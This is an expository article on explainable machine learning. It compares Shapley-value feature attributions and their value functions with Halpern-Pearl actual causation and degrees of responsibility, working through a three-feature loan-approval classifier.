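# Comparing Shapley values with causal and necessity-based explanations of classifier decisions

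## Explaining a single classifier decision

A classifier is a function that takes a description of a case, such as a loan application, and returns a class, such as "approve" or "deny". The description consists of features (income, loan amount, years in the job), and each feature takes one value from a set of possible values. An instance is one input, with a value for every feature, whose classification somebody wants to understand.

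Machine learning produces many classifiers by fitting a function to past cases. The fitted function may contain millions of numbers, and reading them would not show a rejected applicant why the bank refused. Researchers have therefore looked for explanations that need only the classifier's behaviour. They alter the inputs, record the outputs, and work out which features mattered for a particular instance. One family of methods divides the output among the features using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. Another uses theories of causation to find the features that the result depended on or that were enough to produce it.

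### Scores and decisions

A classifier usually computes a number from the input, called the score, before it outputs a class, called the decision. *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) defines a classifier broadly enough to cover both, as a function that gives every class label a value between 0 and 1. The values are probabilities if they always add up to 1, and the output is simply a class if one label gets 1 and all the others get 0.

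In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) argue for distinguishing explanations of a model's prediction from explanations of the decision based on it. A credit model may estimate the probability that an applicant will default. The lender then combines this estimate with other factors, such as the interest rate, and applies a threshold, so an applicant with a fairly high probability of default may still get the loan if the rate is high enough. An explanation of why the model predicts that an applicant will probably default therefore need not explain why the lender denies the applicant credit.

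A toy example from the same paper shows that a feature can strongly affect a classifier's score without ever affecting its decision. Three features A1, A2 and A3 each take the value 0 or 1. The score is A1 + A2 + 10·A1·A3 + 10·A2·A3, and the decision is positive whenever the score is at least 1. With all three features at 1, the score is 22. Setting A3 to 0 lowers the score to 2, but the decision stays positive. A3 can never change the decision, because it adds to the score only when A1 or A2 is 1, and either of those already brings the score to 1. A3 therefore belongs in an explanation of the score but not in an explanation of the decision.

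One can easily fix this problem by coding the decision itself as 1 or 0 and explaining that number instead of the score. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues do so, the Shapley value of A3 drops to zero. Some disagreements remain after this fix, and they are harder to resolve.

### Two questions about one output

Someone asking why a classifier gave a certain output may want to know how much each feature contributed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko open with a simple model that predicts whether a Titanic passenger survived. The prior probability of survival is 32%, and the model predicts 67% for one adult woman travelling third class. The explanation attaches a signed number to each feature value. Being female accounts for the increase, travelling third class lowers the predicted probability, and being an adult lowers it slightly.

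The person may instead want to know which features the decision depended on and which were enough to guarantee it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender who refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The application with the higher income is a counterfactual example, meaning a changed version of the instance that receives a different decision. The answer is a feature or a set of features, and no feature is assigned a share of the decision.

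Roughly, a feature value is necessary if the decision would have been different without it, and sufficient if it would have guaranteed the decision whatever the other features had been. Both words have several conflicting definitions, so calling a feature "necessary" without giving a definition tells the reader little. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article critical of Shapley values as explanations, uses sufficiency to answer "Why this class?" and necessity to answer "Why not another?" The first answer is a smallest set of feature values that guarantees the class, and the second is a smallest set of features whose change could lead to another class.

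A feature's contribution to a decision does not establish whether changing that feature would change the decision. Suppose a lender turns an applicant down, and a list of weights ranks annual income and loan amount as the two most important features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out that the applicant still does not know whether a higher income or a smaller loan would have been enough alone, whether both were needed, or whether even both would have failed. They add, fairly, that this is not a criticism of the weights, which were not designed to explain decisions.

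A counterfactual example describes one way to get a different decision and leaves out the others. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the nearest changes that would give each student an average predicted score. The changes included race for the Black students in their sample but not for the white students, although the same network made all the predictions. So a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that race affected the prediction, but the absence of race from a counterfactual isn't evidence that race had no effect.

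Readers of a ranked list of feature weights easily take the top feature to be the reason for the decision, which implies that the decision depends on that feature. The dispute between the two approaches is about whether the weights support that conclusion. It seems right that people with different questions should use different tools, but that doesn't settle the dispute.

### Where the two approaches come from

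The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in *A Value for n-Person Games* (1953). It is a way to divide a team's earnings among members who are not equally useful, and whose usefulness depends on who else is on the team. Shapley later described a player's value as "his expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967). If the members join one at a time, a member's value is the amount by which earnings rise when that member joins, averaged over all possible orders.

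Štrumbelj and Kononenko treat the feature values of an instance as the players, and the difference between the classifier's output for that instance and its average output when no feature value is known as the earnings. They wanted to fix a defect in earlier general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. In the expression "1 OR 1", hiding either value still leaves the result certain to be 1, so these methods would give both values zero relevance, which cannot correctly explain why the result is 1. Štrumbelj and Kononenko instead consider every subset of the features. Knowing both values raises the probability of a 1 from three quarters to one, and their method credits each value with half of that increase, or one eighth.

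Seven years later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a sum of one effect per feature. Three of the six already used Shapley's equations, one of them for linear regression. Lundberg and Lee argued that Shapley values are the only such effects that meet three conditions they considered desirable, and proposed faster ways to estimate these values. SHAP now refers to both the family of methods and the software.

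The causal approach to explanation began in philosophy, before it was applied to classifiers. *Causes and Conditions* (Mackie, 1965) considers experts who trace a house fire to a short-circuit. The short-circuit was not necessary for a fire, since an overturned oil stove could also have started one. It was not sufficient either, because there would have been no fire without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. Mackie proposes that the cause was an indispensable part of a larger set of conditions that was sufficient but not necessary for the fire.

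Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, thought that accounts based on laws and sufficient conditions were unlikely to succeed. They tend to count things as causes that are not, such as side effects of the real cause, or events that would have produced the result if something else had not done so first. Lewis started instead from the idea that a cause makes a difference. On his account, one event causes another if the second would not have occurred without the first, or if a chain of such dependences connects them.

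Redundancy makes trouble here too. Two fires advance on a house, and fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have done so. Without A the house would have burned anyway, so its destruction does not depend on A, yet most people would name A as the cause. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, handle such cases with structural equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of others, and an intervention replaces an equation with a fixed value. An actual cause, in their sense, need only make a difference under some suitable contingency, for instance that nobody started fire B. Which contingencies are suitable is the delicate part of the definition. (Lewis later revised the 1973 theory quite radically because of doubts about cases where one cause pre-empts another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* recounts.)

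Another of Halpern and Pearl's examples is a forest fire that either lightning or a lit match could have started on its own. As in "1 OR 1", removing just one of the causes changes nothing because the other is enough. Shapley's method handles this case by averaging over all the subsets, while Halpern and Pearl's looks for a circumstance in which the candidate cause is decisive.

Counterfactual explanations brought causal ideas to the explanation of automated decisions. Fernández-Loría and colleagues credit an early version to Martens and Provost, who in 2014 explained a document's classification by finding words whose removal would change that classification. Wachter and colleagues wrote with the European Union's data protection law in mind, and took from Lewis the idea of the closest possible world in which the outcome is different. They wanted explanations that help people understand a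 decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, without requiring the system's owner to reveal its inner workings.

### Causes in the model and causes in the world

"The applicant's low income caused the refusal" can be a statement about the classifier. We can test this by raising the income entry, keeping the other entries fixed, and checking whether the classifier's decision changes. The sentence can also be a statement about people, jobs and debts, which is much harder to check because in the world the features also cause one another.

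Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, explains why the first kind of statement is so easy to test. If the model is deterministic, easy to query and does not change between runs, the usual obstacles to causal inference do not apply. The experimenter sets every input, so no hidden factor can confound the result. Anyone with access to the model can also run it both with and without a change to the input, whereas a doctor can never observe the same patient both treated and untreated.

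A causal statement can be true of a model but false of the world. Watson retells the story of a model trained to predict deaths among pneumonia patients, which gave patients with asthma a low probability of dying. Doctors knew that these patients were in special danger and sent them quickly to intensive care, where the extra attention lowered their death rate. The training data recorded that low rate, so an entry for asthma did cause the model to predict a lower risk. A hospital that concluded that asthma itself lowers the risk would be wrong, and could kill people if it rationed care on that basis.

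For Watson, whether an explanation should describe the model or the world depends on its purpose. Someone who suspects that a diagnostic program discriminates by race needs to know what the program does with race, while someone who hopes to learn about the disease needs an explanation of the world. Wachter and colleagues deliberately chose to explain the model, and treated the features as if each could vary on its own. They argued that a causal model linking, for example, a woman's age, number of pregnancies and body mass index is very hard to build, is even harder to explain to a lay person, and may not be relevant. They allow that experts choosing a treatment might want one.

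This choice looks safe for understanding and contesting a decision, but less safe for advice. "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" is true of the classifier. But an applicant may have to change jobs to earn that much, and if the lender also counts years with the same employer, the higher income may not be enough. From here on, "cause" means a cause in the model unless stated otherwise.

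### A lender with three features

One small classifier is enough to bring out most of the differences between the two approaches. A lender looks at whether the applicant has a steady income (x1), collateral, meaning property that the lender can seize if the payments stop (x2), and a guarantor, meaning a person who promises to pay in the applicant's place (x3). Each feature is 1 if the applicant has it and 0 otherwise. The lender approves if there is a steady income together with collateral or a guarantor or both:

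approve = x1 AND (x2 OR x3)

| Steady income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Guarantor (x3) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | deny |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | deny |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | deny |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | deny |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | deny |

The instance is the applicant in the top row, who has all three features and gets the loan. Unless stated otherwise, all eight inputs are equally likely, so an applicant we know nothing about has a three in eight chance of approval.

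The example leaves out two complications. First, approval is coded as 1 and denial as 0, so the score and the decision are the same number, and a gap between them cannot explain why two methods disagree about this applicant. Second, all inputs are equally likely, so no feature gives any information about another. Štrumbelj and Kononenko make the same assumption because it favours no feature in advance. It would be false among real borrowers, if only because people with a steady income find it easier to buy property that can serve as collateral.

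The lender requires a steady income and one form of security, either collateral or a guarantor. The applicant has all three, so the loan would still be approved if either the collateral or the guarantor were removed. This makes it unclear which features explain the approval. Perhaps neither form of security explains anything, or each counts as half a reason, or each counts as fully as it would have alone. It is also unclear how much more of the explanation, if any, belongs to the steady income, which the lender requires in every case.

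## How Shapley values are computed and what fixes them

A cooperative game consists of a set N of n players and a function v that assigns a number v(S), the worth of S, to every group of players S, called a coalition. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of a parliament with 100 seats, where two parties hold 46 seats each, one holds 5, and three hold one each. A coalition is worth 1 if it has the 51 votes needed to pass a law and 0 if it doesn't. Any two of the three largest parties have a majority, and a one-seat party never turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The Shapley value therefore gives one third to each of the three largest parties, including the party with 5 seats, and nothing to the rest. The number of seats a party holds affects its Shapley value only through what the party adds to coalitions.

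The amount a player i adds to a coalition S is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), the marginal contribution of i to S. The Shapley value of i is a weighted average of these contributions over all coalitions that do not already contain i:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over all S ⊆ N without i

Each weight is the probability that player i finds exactly the members of S in a room when the players enter one at a time and all n! orders are equally likely. This happens when the members of S enter before i, in any of |S|! orders, and everyone else enters after i, in any of (n − |S| − 1)! orders. The probability is therefore |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!. With three players, the weight is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one particular other player, and 1/3 when S contains both of the others.

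### Turning the lender into a game

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that machine learning models are not cooperative games. The lender's rule, for example, needs values for all three features, so it has no output for an applicant if we know only that she has collateral. To get a game, we have to choose a value function, which assigns a payoff to each set S of features. The usual choice is to hold the features in S at the instance's values, draw the others from a reference distribution, and average the output.

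With all eight inputs equally likely and nothing fixed, the lender's average output is v(∅) = 3/8. Fixing the steady income raises it to v(1) = 3/4, because the lender then refuses only applicants with neither collateral nor a guarantor. Fixing the collateral, the guarantor or both makes approval depend on income alone, so v(2) = v(3) = v(23) = 1/2. Income with one or both forms of security guarantees the loan, so v(12) = v(13) = v(123) = 1.

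Each row of the following table adds the features in one order and lists what each of them contributes.

| Order of arrival | Steady income (x1) | Collateral (x2) | Guarantor (x3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| income, collateral, guarantor | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 |
| income, guarantor, collateral | 3/8 | 0 | 1/4 |
| collateral, income, guarantor | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
| collateral, guarantor, income | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0 |
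| guarantor, income, collateral | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| guarantor, collateral, income | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 |
| Average | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 5/8, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 (approval) and the average output of 3/8.

Collateral gets credit only in the three orders where it comes before the guarantor, because whichever security comes second adds nothing. Each form of security therefore gets some credit, but much less than it would without the other. If the lender accepted only collateral, so that the rule was x1 AND x2, the same calculation would give income and collateral 3/8 each. Allowing a guarantor as an alternative cuts the credit for collateral from 3/8 to 1/12, although this applicant's collateral is unchanged.

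### The axioms and the uniqueness theorem

Shapley derived the formula from axioms, which are conditions that a rule for dividing the worth of any game should satisfy. The list now in common use has four axioms, and *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) states them for value functions u and v and numbers α and β.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the whole gain | Σ φᵢ(v) = v(N) − v(∅) |
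| Symmetry | Players who add the same to every coalition get the same share | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for all S without i and j, then φᵢ(v) = φⱼ(v) |
| Null player | A player who never adds anything gets nothing | If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for all S, then φᵢ(v) = 0 |
| Linearity | Shares in a weighted sum of games are the weighted sums of the shares | φᵢ(αu + βv) = αφᵢ(u) + βφᵢ(v) |

(Shapley's original list had only three. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' article *Shapley value* shows, he worded efficiency so that it also covers null players.)

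By the uniqueness theorem, the Shapley formula is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. We can see why in a simpler game from the same lender, where every feature outside S is set to 0, so v(S) is the decision for an applicant who has only the features in S. Then v(12), v(13) and v(123) equal 1, and every other coalition has value 0.

We can build this game from three simpler ones. Game A assigns 1 to any coalition that contains both income and collateral, game B assigns 1 to any that contains both income and a guarantor, and game C assigns 1 only to all three together. The lender's game is A + B − C, where subtracting C keeps the full set from having a value of 2. In A, the guarantor is a null player and the other two are symmetric, so they must get 1/2 each. In B, income and the guarantor get 1/2 each for the same reason. In C, all three are symmetric and get 1/3 each. By linearity,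 income gets 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each form of security gets 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The axioms determine every value here, and they do so in any game because every game is a weighted sum of games of this kind.

In the game with equally likely inputs, efficiency and symmetry require only that collateral and guarantor get the same share and that the three shares add up to 5/8. They would allow giving all of it to income, or 5/24 to each feature. Linearity rules these out by tying the lender's game to other games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to games made by adding and subtracting the original game's subgames, which are versions of it in which only some of the players take part. Even so, Serrano regards additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums, as the axiom with the least normative content, and researchers disagree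 about whether explanations ought to obey it.

The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value can be derived without assuming linearity. It is the only method that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and marginality, which requires that a player whose marginal contributions are the same in two games get the same share in both. Lundberg and Lee based their case for SHAP on Young's theorem. Their three conditions are local accuracy (the credits add up to the model's output), missingness (a feature that is absent from the input gets no credit) and consistency (if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its credit must not fall). Lundberg and Lee thought that these conditions made symmetry redundant.

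*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that this is a mistake. A rule that always adds the features in one fixed order, and credits each with what it contributes there, meets all three conditions but does not give Shapley values. The credits add up correctly, and because a feature's credit is one of its marginal contributions, it cannot fall if none of those contributions falls. For the lender, the order in the first row of the table would give 3/8 to income, 1/4 to collateral and 0 to the guarantor, though the lender treats the two forms of security identically. The paper's own example is a model that multiplies three features, all equal to 1 in the instance and rarely 1 elsewhere. The fixed order gives almost all the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley values are equal.

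*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) proves uniqueness by adding a restricted version of symmetry back to the other conditions. Without symmetry, any weighting of the orders in which features are added satisfies the other three axioms. Frye and colleagues use this freedom to add known causes before their effects.

### Baseline, marginal and conditional value functions

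The theorem applies to a game that has already been specified. This suits Shapley's subject, where each team's earnings are facts about the players. For a classifier, however, a coalition's worth depends on what we do with the features outside it. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say this choice is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based explanation. Once we have chosen v, the theorem settles how to divide the credit, so Sundararajan and Najmi seem to go too far when they say that the variety of value functions makes the uniqueness result "meaningless". But the theorem can't show that one SHAP explanation is right and another, computed from a different v, is wrong.

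Three value functions are in common use. Here, f is the model's output, x_S is the instance's values on the features in S, and R is the set of features outside S.

The baseline value function takes the missing values from one fixed reference input b:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)

The marginal value function draws the missing values from the reference distribution, ignoring the values in S, and averages the output:

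v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

The conditional value function averages the output only over inputs that agree with the instance on S:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Much of the literature calls the marginal version "interventional", because it sets the features in S by hand, whatever the others are.

All three explain the same instance differently. In the table below, half the applicants in the "linked" population have both a steady income and collateral, and the other half have neither. Each applicant has a guarantor with probability 1/2, independently of income and collateral.

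| Value function | Steady income | Collateral | Guarantor | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, all inputs equally likely | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 5/8 |
| Baseline: applicant with nothing | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Baseline: applicant with income only | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Baseline: applicant with both securities but no income | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marginal, linked population | 5/12 | 1/24 | 1/24 | 1/2 |
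| Conditional, linked population | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

Depending on the baseline, the steady income can receive all of the credit or none. If the baseline is somebody who also has a steady income, the income makes no difference and gets zero. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that someone refused a loan may therefore want a baseline that matches them on whatever they can't change, so that only features they can change receive credit.

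A baseline of all zeros can mislead. Chen and colleagues use one to explain the same prediction of a linear model twice. Being male gets a credit of 0 when they code male as 0, but −10 when they code female as 0, although the model and the person are the same. Replacing the zeros with averages removes this problem, but nobody in the data has the average value of a two-valued gender feature.

Averaging over many baselines avoids having to pick one. Chen and colleagues note that marginal Shapley values are exactly such an average, and this holds for the lender when each of the eight possible applicants serves in turn as the baseline. With any of the three approved applicants as the baseline, every feature gets zero credit, since there is no difference to explain. With any of the three who lack an income but have some security, income gets all the credit. If the baseline applicant has only an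 income, each security gets half the credit. If the applicant has nothing, income gets 2/3 and each security gets 1/6. The average for income is therefore (3 + 2/3)/8 = 11/24, which combines comparisons that give income anywhere from no credit to all of it.

Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the marginal and conditional versions coincide when the features are independent, so the lender example needs a second population to separate them. In the linked population, every applicant with collateral also has a steady income. Knowing that an applicant has collateral therefore makes approval certain, and the conditional version gives collateral as much credit as income. The guarantor gets no credit, because nobody in that population needs one. The marginal version also includes applicants with collateral and no income, who never occur in that population, and it still treats collateral and the guarantor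 alike.

With dependent features, the conditional version can credit a feature that the model ignores. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of a model that returns the square of y and ignores x. Nearly all inputs have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but in one very rare input both are 5. The output for that input is 25, against an average of about 2.5. Knowing that x is 5 is enough to infer that y is 5, so each feature gets half of the 22.5 difference. This does not break the null player axiom, because in the conditional game knowing x changes the expected output. Every version satisfies the axioms for its own game, so Chen and colleagues warn against confusing axioms about the game with axioms about the model.

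The size of a credit can also mislead. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model returns 100x + y, and the inputs (x, y) = (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely. Raising y always raises the output. Yet when x is 1, the conditional credit for y is about 16 if y is 0 and about −8 if y is 1. This happens because y = 0 implies x = 1 in this population, so the expected output is higher when y is 0 than when y is 1.

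Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict how diabetes progressed in 442 patients. The model used three of the ten features, but conditional Shapley values computed from the training data also gave credit to the other seven, while baseline Shapley values gave them zero. If no other patient shares any of the instance's exact measurements, fixing a single feature leaves only the instance itself to average over. The first feature fixed then gets all the credit, and since each feature comes first equally often across the orderings, all ten get equal credit. A tiny amount of random noise in the data is enough to cause this. One can count near matches as matches, but the credits then depend on how close a match must be.

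Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the baseline version, partly because they can prove that it is the only method that satisfies a set of axioms about the model itself. Two of these axioms are that a feature the model ignores gets no credit, and that a temperature gets the same credit whether it is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This closes part of the gap, but the user still has to supply the baseline, and the table shows how much the Shapley values depend on it. Other researchers defend the marginal version, the conditional version, or value functions built on a causal graph of the features.

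### Computing the values and estimating them

The lender has eight coalitions. A model with n features has 2ⁿ, which is over a billion for 30 features, and each may need an average over many reference inputs. One remedy is to sample orders at random and average the contributions in those. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses linear regression instead. It describes each coalition by a row of ones and zeros for the features in and out of it, and fits a weighted sum of these indicators to the payoffs v(S). The fit must match the empty and the full coalition exactly, and every other coalition S gets the weight

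(n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|) ]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With these weights the regression coefficients are exactly the Shapley values, provided that all coalitions enter the regression. In practice the software uses a sample of them.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function, then assumed independent features to make the calculation feasible. Popular programs therefore often compute something other than the original definition. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) report in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* that Kernel SHAP and Tree SHAP (a faster method for models made of decision trees) typically compute the marginal version.

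Some models have a structure that makes exact computation faster. Marzouk and colleagues show that the time to compute exact baseline or marginal values grows only polynomially with the size of the problem for decision trees and for groups of trees whose numerical outputs are added. When the reference distribution is a data set, exact conditional values are NP-hard to compute even for a single tree, meaning that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. Marginal values are also hard to compute for groups of trees that vote on a class, and even baseline values are hard to compute for neural networks. Explaining the decision instead of the score removes one source of confusion, but it can make exact computation much harder for a group of trees.

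Estimated values can therefore differ from exact ones for several reasons. If the program samples coalitions, two runs may give different values, but more sampling reduces the error. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) notes that, for a fixed way of estimating v, no sampling variance remains once the program has evaluated every coalition. *Shapley Values* (2025) measures the error by comparing Kernel SHAP's estimates at different sample sizes with the exact values in a small game, which has only 14 coalitions besides the empty and full ones.

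The payoffs v(S) may also be estimates. For the marginal version, a random sample of reference inputs gives the right answer on average. The conditional version is harder to estimate because few people in any data set are, in Chen and colleagues' example, exactly 5.879 feet tall. Programs have to fit a further model to estimate the conditional averages, and its errors are difficult to measure when the true averages are unknown.

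Repeating the calculation does not reveal every error. Deep SHAP, a fast method for neural networks, applies Shapley's formula layer by layer. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the error this can cause with the product of three features, all 1 in the instance and 0 in the baseline. If the network multiplies the first two features before bringing in the third, the credits are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it starts with the last two, they are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The exact baseline Shapley values are 1/3 each. Deep SHAP does not sample coalitions, so repeated runs with the same baseline would give the same wrong values.

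None of these errors affects the lender's Shapley values of 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12, which are calculated from all eight inputs and all eight coalitions. Better software would not change these values, so an objection to them is an objection to Shapley values themselves or to the chosen value function.

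## Causes of a decision and degrees of responsibility

Shapley values average over situations in which some of the applicant's features are unknown. A causal account is based on what the lender would have decided if the applicant, who actually has an income, collateral and a guarantor, had lacked some of these.

### The classifier as a causal model

A Halpern-Pearl structural causal model has two kinds of variables. Factors outside the model determine the exogenous variables, and the model's equations determine the endogenous ones. A context assigns a value to each exogenous variable. If the equations contain no loops, the context determines the value of every endogenous variable.

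The causal model of a classifier is very simple. Chockler and Halpern (2024), in *Explaining Image Classifiers*, describe one in which the context directly determines every pixel of an image, and one further equation computes the label from the pixels. No pixel appears in another pixel's equation, so the pixels are causally independent, meaning that setting some of them never changes the others. The lender's model has the same structure, since the context determines x1, x2 and x3, and the one further equation is approve = x1 AND (x2 OR x3).

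In such a model, a feature value is a but-for cause of the decision if changing that feature alone would change the decision. The steady income passes this test, because the lender refuses anyone without one. The collateral and the guarantor both fail it, because either would have secured the loan without the other. An explanation based on this test therefore omits security, even though the lender would have refused this applicant if she had offered none.

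When either lightning or a match could have started a forest fire alone, neither is a but-for cause of the fire, because the other would still have started it. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) contrasts this with a fire that needs both, where each is a but-for cause.

### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

Halpern's definition keeps the but-for test but applies it to sets of variables, and allows us to freeze other variables while we run it. Let X be a set of variables with actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given context if three conditions hold:

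- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both actually occur.
- **AC2.** There are other values x′ for X, and a (possibly empty) set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not occur if we set X to x′ and held W at its actual values.
- **AC3.** X is minimal, so no smaller set taken from X meets AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the main condition for being a cause, and AC3 excludes unnecessary parts. Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also be a cause.

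In the lender example, the steady income alone is a cause of the approval, because removing it leads to a refusal. The collateral alone is not a cause, because the lender still approves without it, whatever else we hold at its actual value. The collateral and the guarantor together are a cause, because removing both leads to a refusal but removing only one does not. Income and collateral together fail AC3, because income alone is already a cause. The approval therefore has two actual causes, {income} and {collateral, guarantor}. In Halpern's terms, the collateral and the guarantor are each "part of a cause".

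The set W made no difference here, and it never does when the inputs are causally independent. Changing one input leaves the others at their actual values, so holding them fixed has no effect, as a step in one of Chockler and Halpern's proofs shows. For such a classifier, the actual causes are the minimal sets of features whose joint change can alter the decision.

Halpern and Pearl's original definition was more permissive because it let us set the variables in W to values they did not actually have, subject to a further condition. If we suppose there is no guarantor, the decision depends on the collateral, so the collateral would count as a cause in its own right rather than only part of one. The original definition gives worse results in other cases. In an example that Halpern takes from Hopkins and Pearl, a prisoner will die if B fires a gun that A has loaded, or if C fires a gun of his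 own. A loads B's gun, but B never fires it, and C shoots and kills the prisoner. A's loading the gun is not even part of a cause under the 2015 definition, but the original definition makes it a cause of the death because it would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the new definition is a cause under both older versions, but not the other way round, so the new definition is stricter. He tests it against examples. He doesn't claim that it is the right definition, and knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is right. Actual causation has no uniqueness theorem comparable to the one for Shapley values, which holds once we have chosen the value function.

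### Preemption

Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. Both aim perfectly, but Suzy's stone hits first and shatters it. Her throw is not a but-for cause, because Billy's stone would have broken the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption. In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy's and Billy's throws have the same role, just as lightning and the match do in the model of the fire that either could start.

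Halpern and Pearl remedy this by adding variables for the hits. Suzy's stone hits if she throws it. Billy's hits if he throws it and Suzy's does not hit. The bottle shatters if either stone hits. Under AC2, we can now hold fixed the fact that Billy's stone did not hit the bottle. If we then take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because Suzy's stone still hits when we take his throw away.

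We can separate the applicant's two securities in the same way by adapting a variant of the forest fire example from Halpern's paper. If the lender's program looks for a guarantor only when it finds no collateral, we can add a variable that is 1 when a guarantor has made up for missing collateral. This variable is 0 for our applicant. If we hold it at 0 and remove the collateral, the lender refuses, so the collateral is now a cause by itself and the guarantor is not part of any cause. A program that looked for the guarantor first would reverse these roles, even though both programs return the same decision for every possible applicant.

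Halpern regards this sensitivity as a strength, arguing that anyone who puts such a variable into the model cares how the result came about. Methods that use only inputs and outputs, including Shapley values, cannot detect the order of the checks. This doesn't matter to an applicant who wonders whether she still needs her guarantor, but it does matter to a programmer who wants to know which line of code produced the approval.

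Chockler and Halpern adapt the story to images. Two pixels are coupled so that the second is off whenever the first is on, even if the second has power. A classifier labels the image "active" if either pixel is on. In the actual image both have power, so the first is on and the second is off. If the first pixel had been off, the second would have turned on and the label would have stayed the same, so the first pixel is not a but-for cause. It is still an actual cause, because the label depends on it when we hold the second pixel off.

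Existing image tools would also identify the first pixel, but only because they ignore the coupling. Editing one pixel of a stored image leaves the other unchanged, which is equivalent to holding it fixed. The tools identify the right pixel here, but a user who then expected the label to change after cutting that pixel's power would be wrong.

### Degrees of responsibility

So far a feature value either is a cause (or part of one) or it isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, an earlier paper, grade causes instead. The degree of responsibility of a cause is

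1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values must change before the outcome depends on this one. Anything that is not a cause gets 0. If a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before any single vote becomes decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each of the six has responsibility 1. The word carries no moral judgement here, since the definition ignores intentions and the alternatives that a person had.

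The applicant's income has responsibility 1 because the decision depends on it without any other change. The decision depends on the collateral only after one change, removing the guarantor, so the collateral has responsibility 1/2. The guarantor has responsibility 1/2 for the same reason. Chockler and Halpern use the original definition of cause, under which the collateral is a cause by itself. Under the 2015 definition, we can divide 1 by the size of the smallest cause that contains the feature, which gives the same numbers for this applicant.

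These degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of a total. The Shapley values from the previous section were 11/24, 1/12 and 1/12. Both methods rank income first and the two securities equally, but income's degree of responsibility is twice that of either security, while its Shapley value is five and a half times as large. Responsibility doesn't require a reference distribution, but it does require a causal model and can change with that model. For example, Suzy's responsibility is 1/2 in the model without the hits, where we have to suppose that Billy doesn't throw. It is 1 in the model with the hits, where holding Billy's miss fixed changes nothing from the actual situation. It returns to 1/2 if we rule out cases in which a perfectly aimed stone misses.

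Responsibility depends only on the smallest number of changes needed to make a cause decisive, so it ignores other differences between causes. Bertossi (2020), in *Score-Based Explanations in Data Management and Machine Learning*, gives an example with six links that form three separate routes from a to b: a direct link, a route of two links and a route of three. We want to know why b can be reached from a. A link becomes decisive only after we cut the other two routes, which takes two changes, so all six links have responsibility 1/3. Bertossi finds this counterintuitive, since the direct link provides a route by itself and each of the others does so only in combination with other links.

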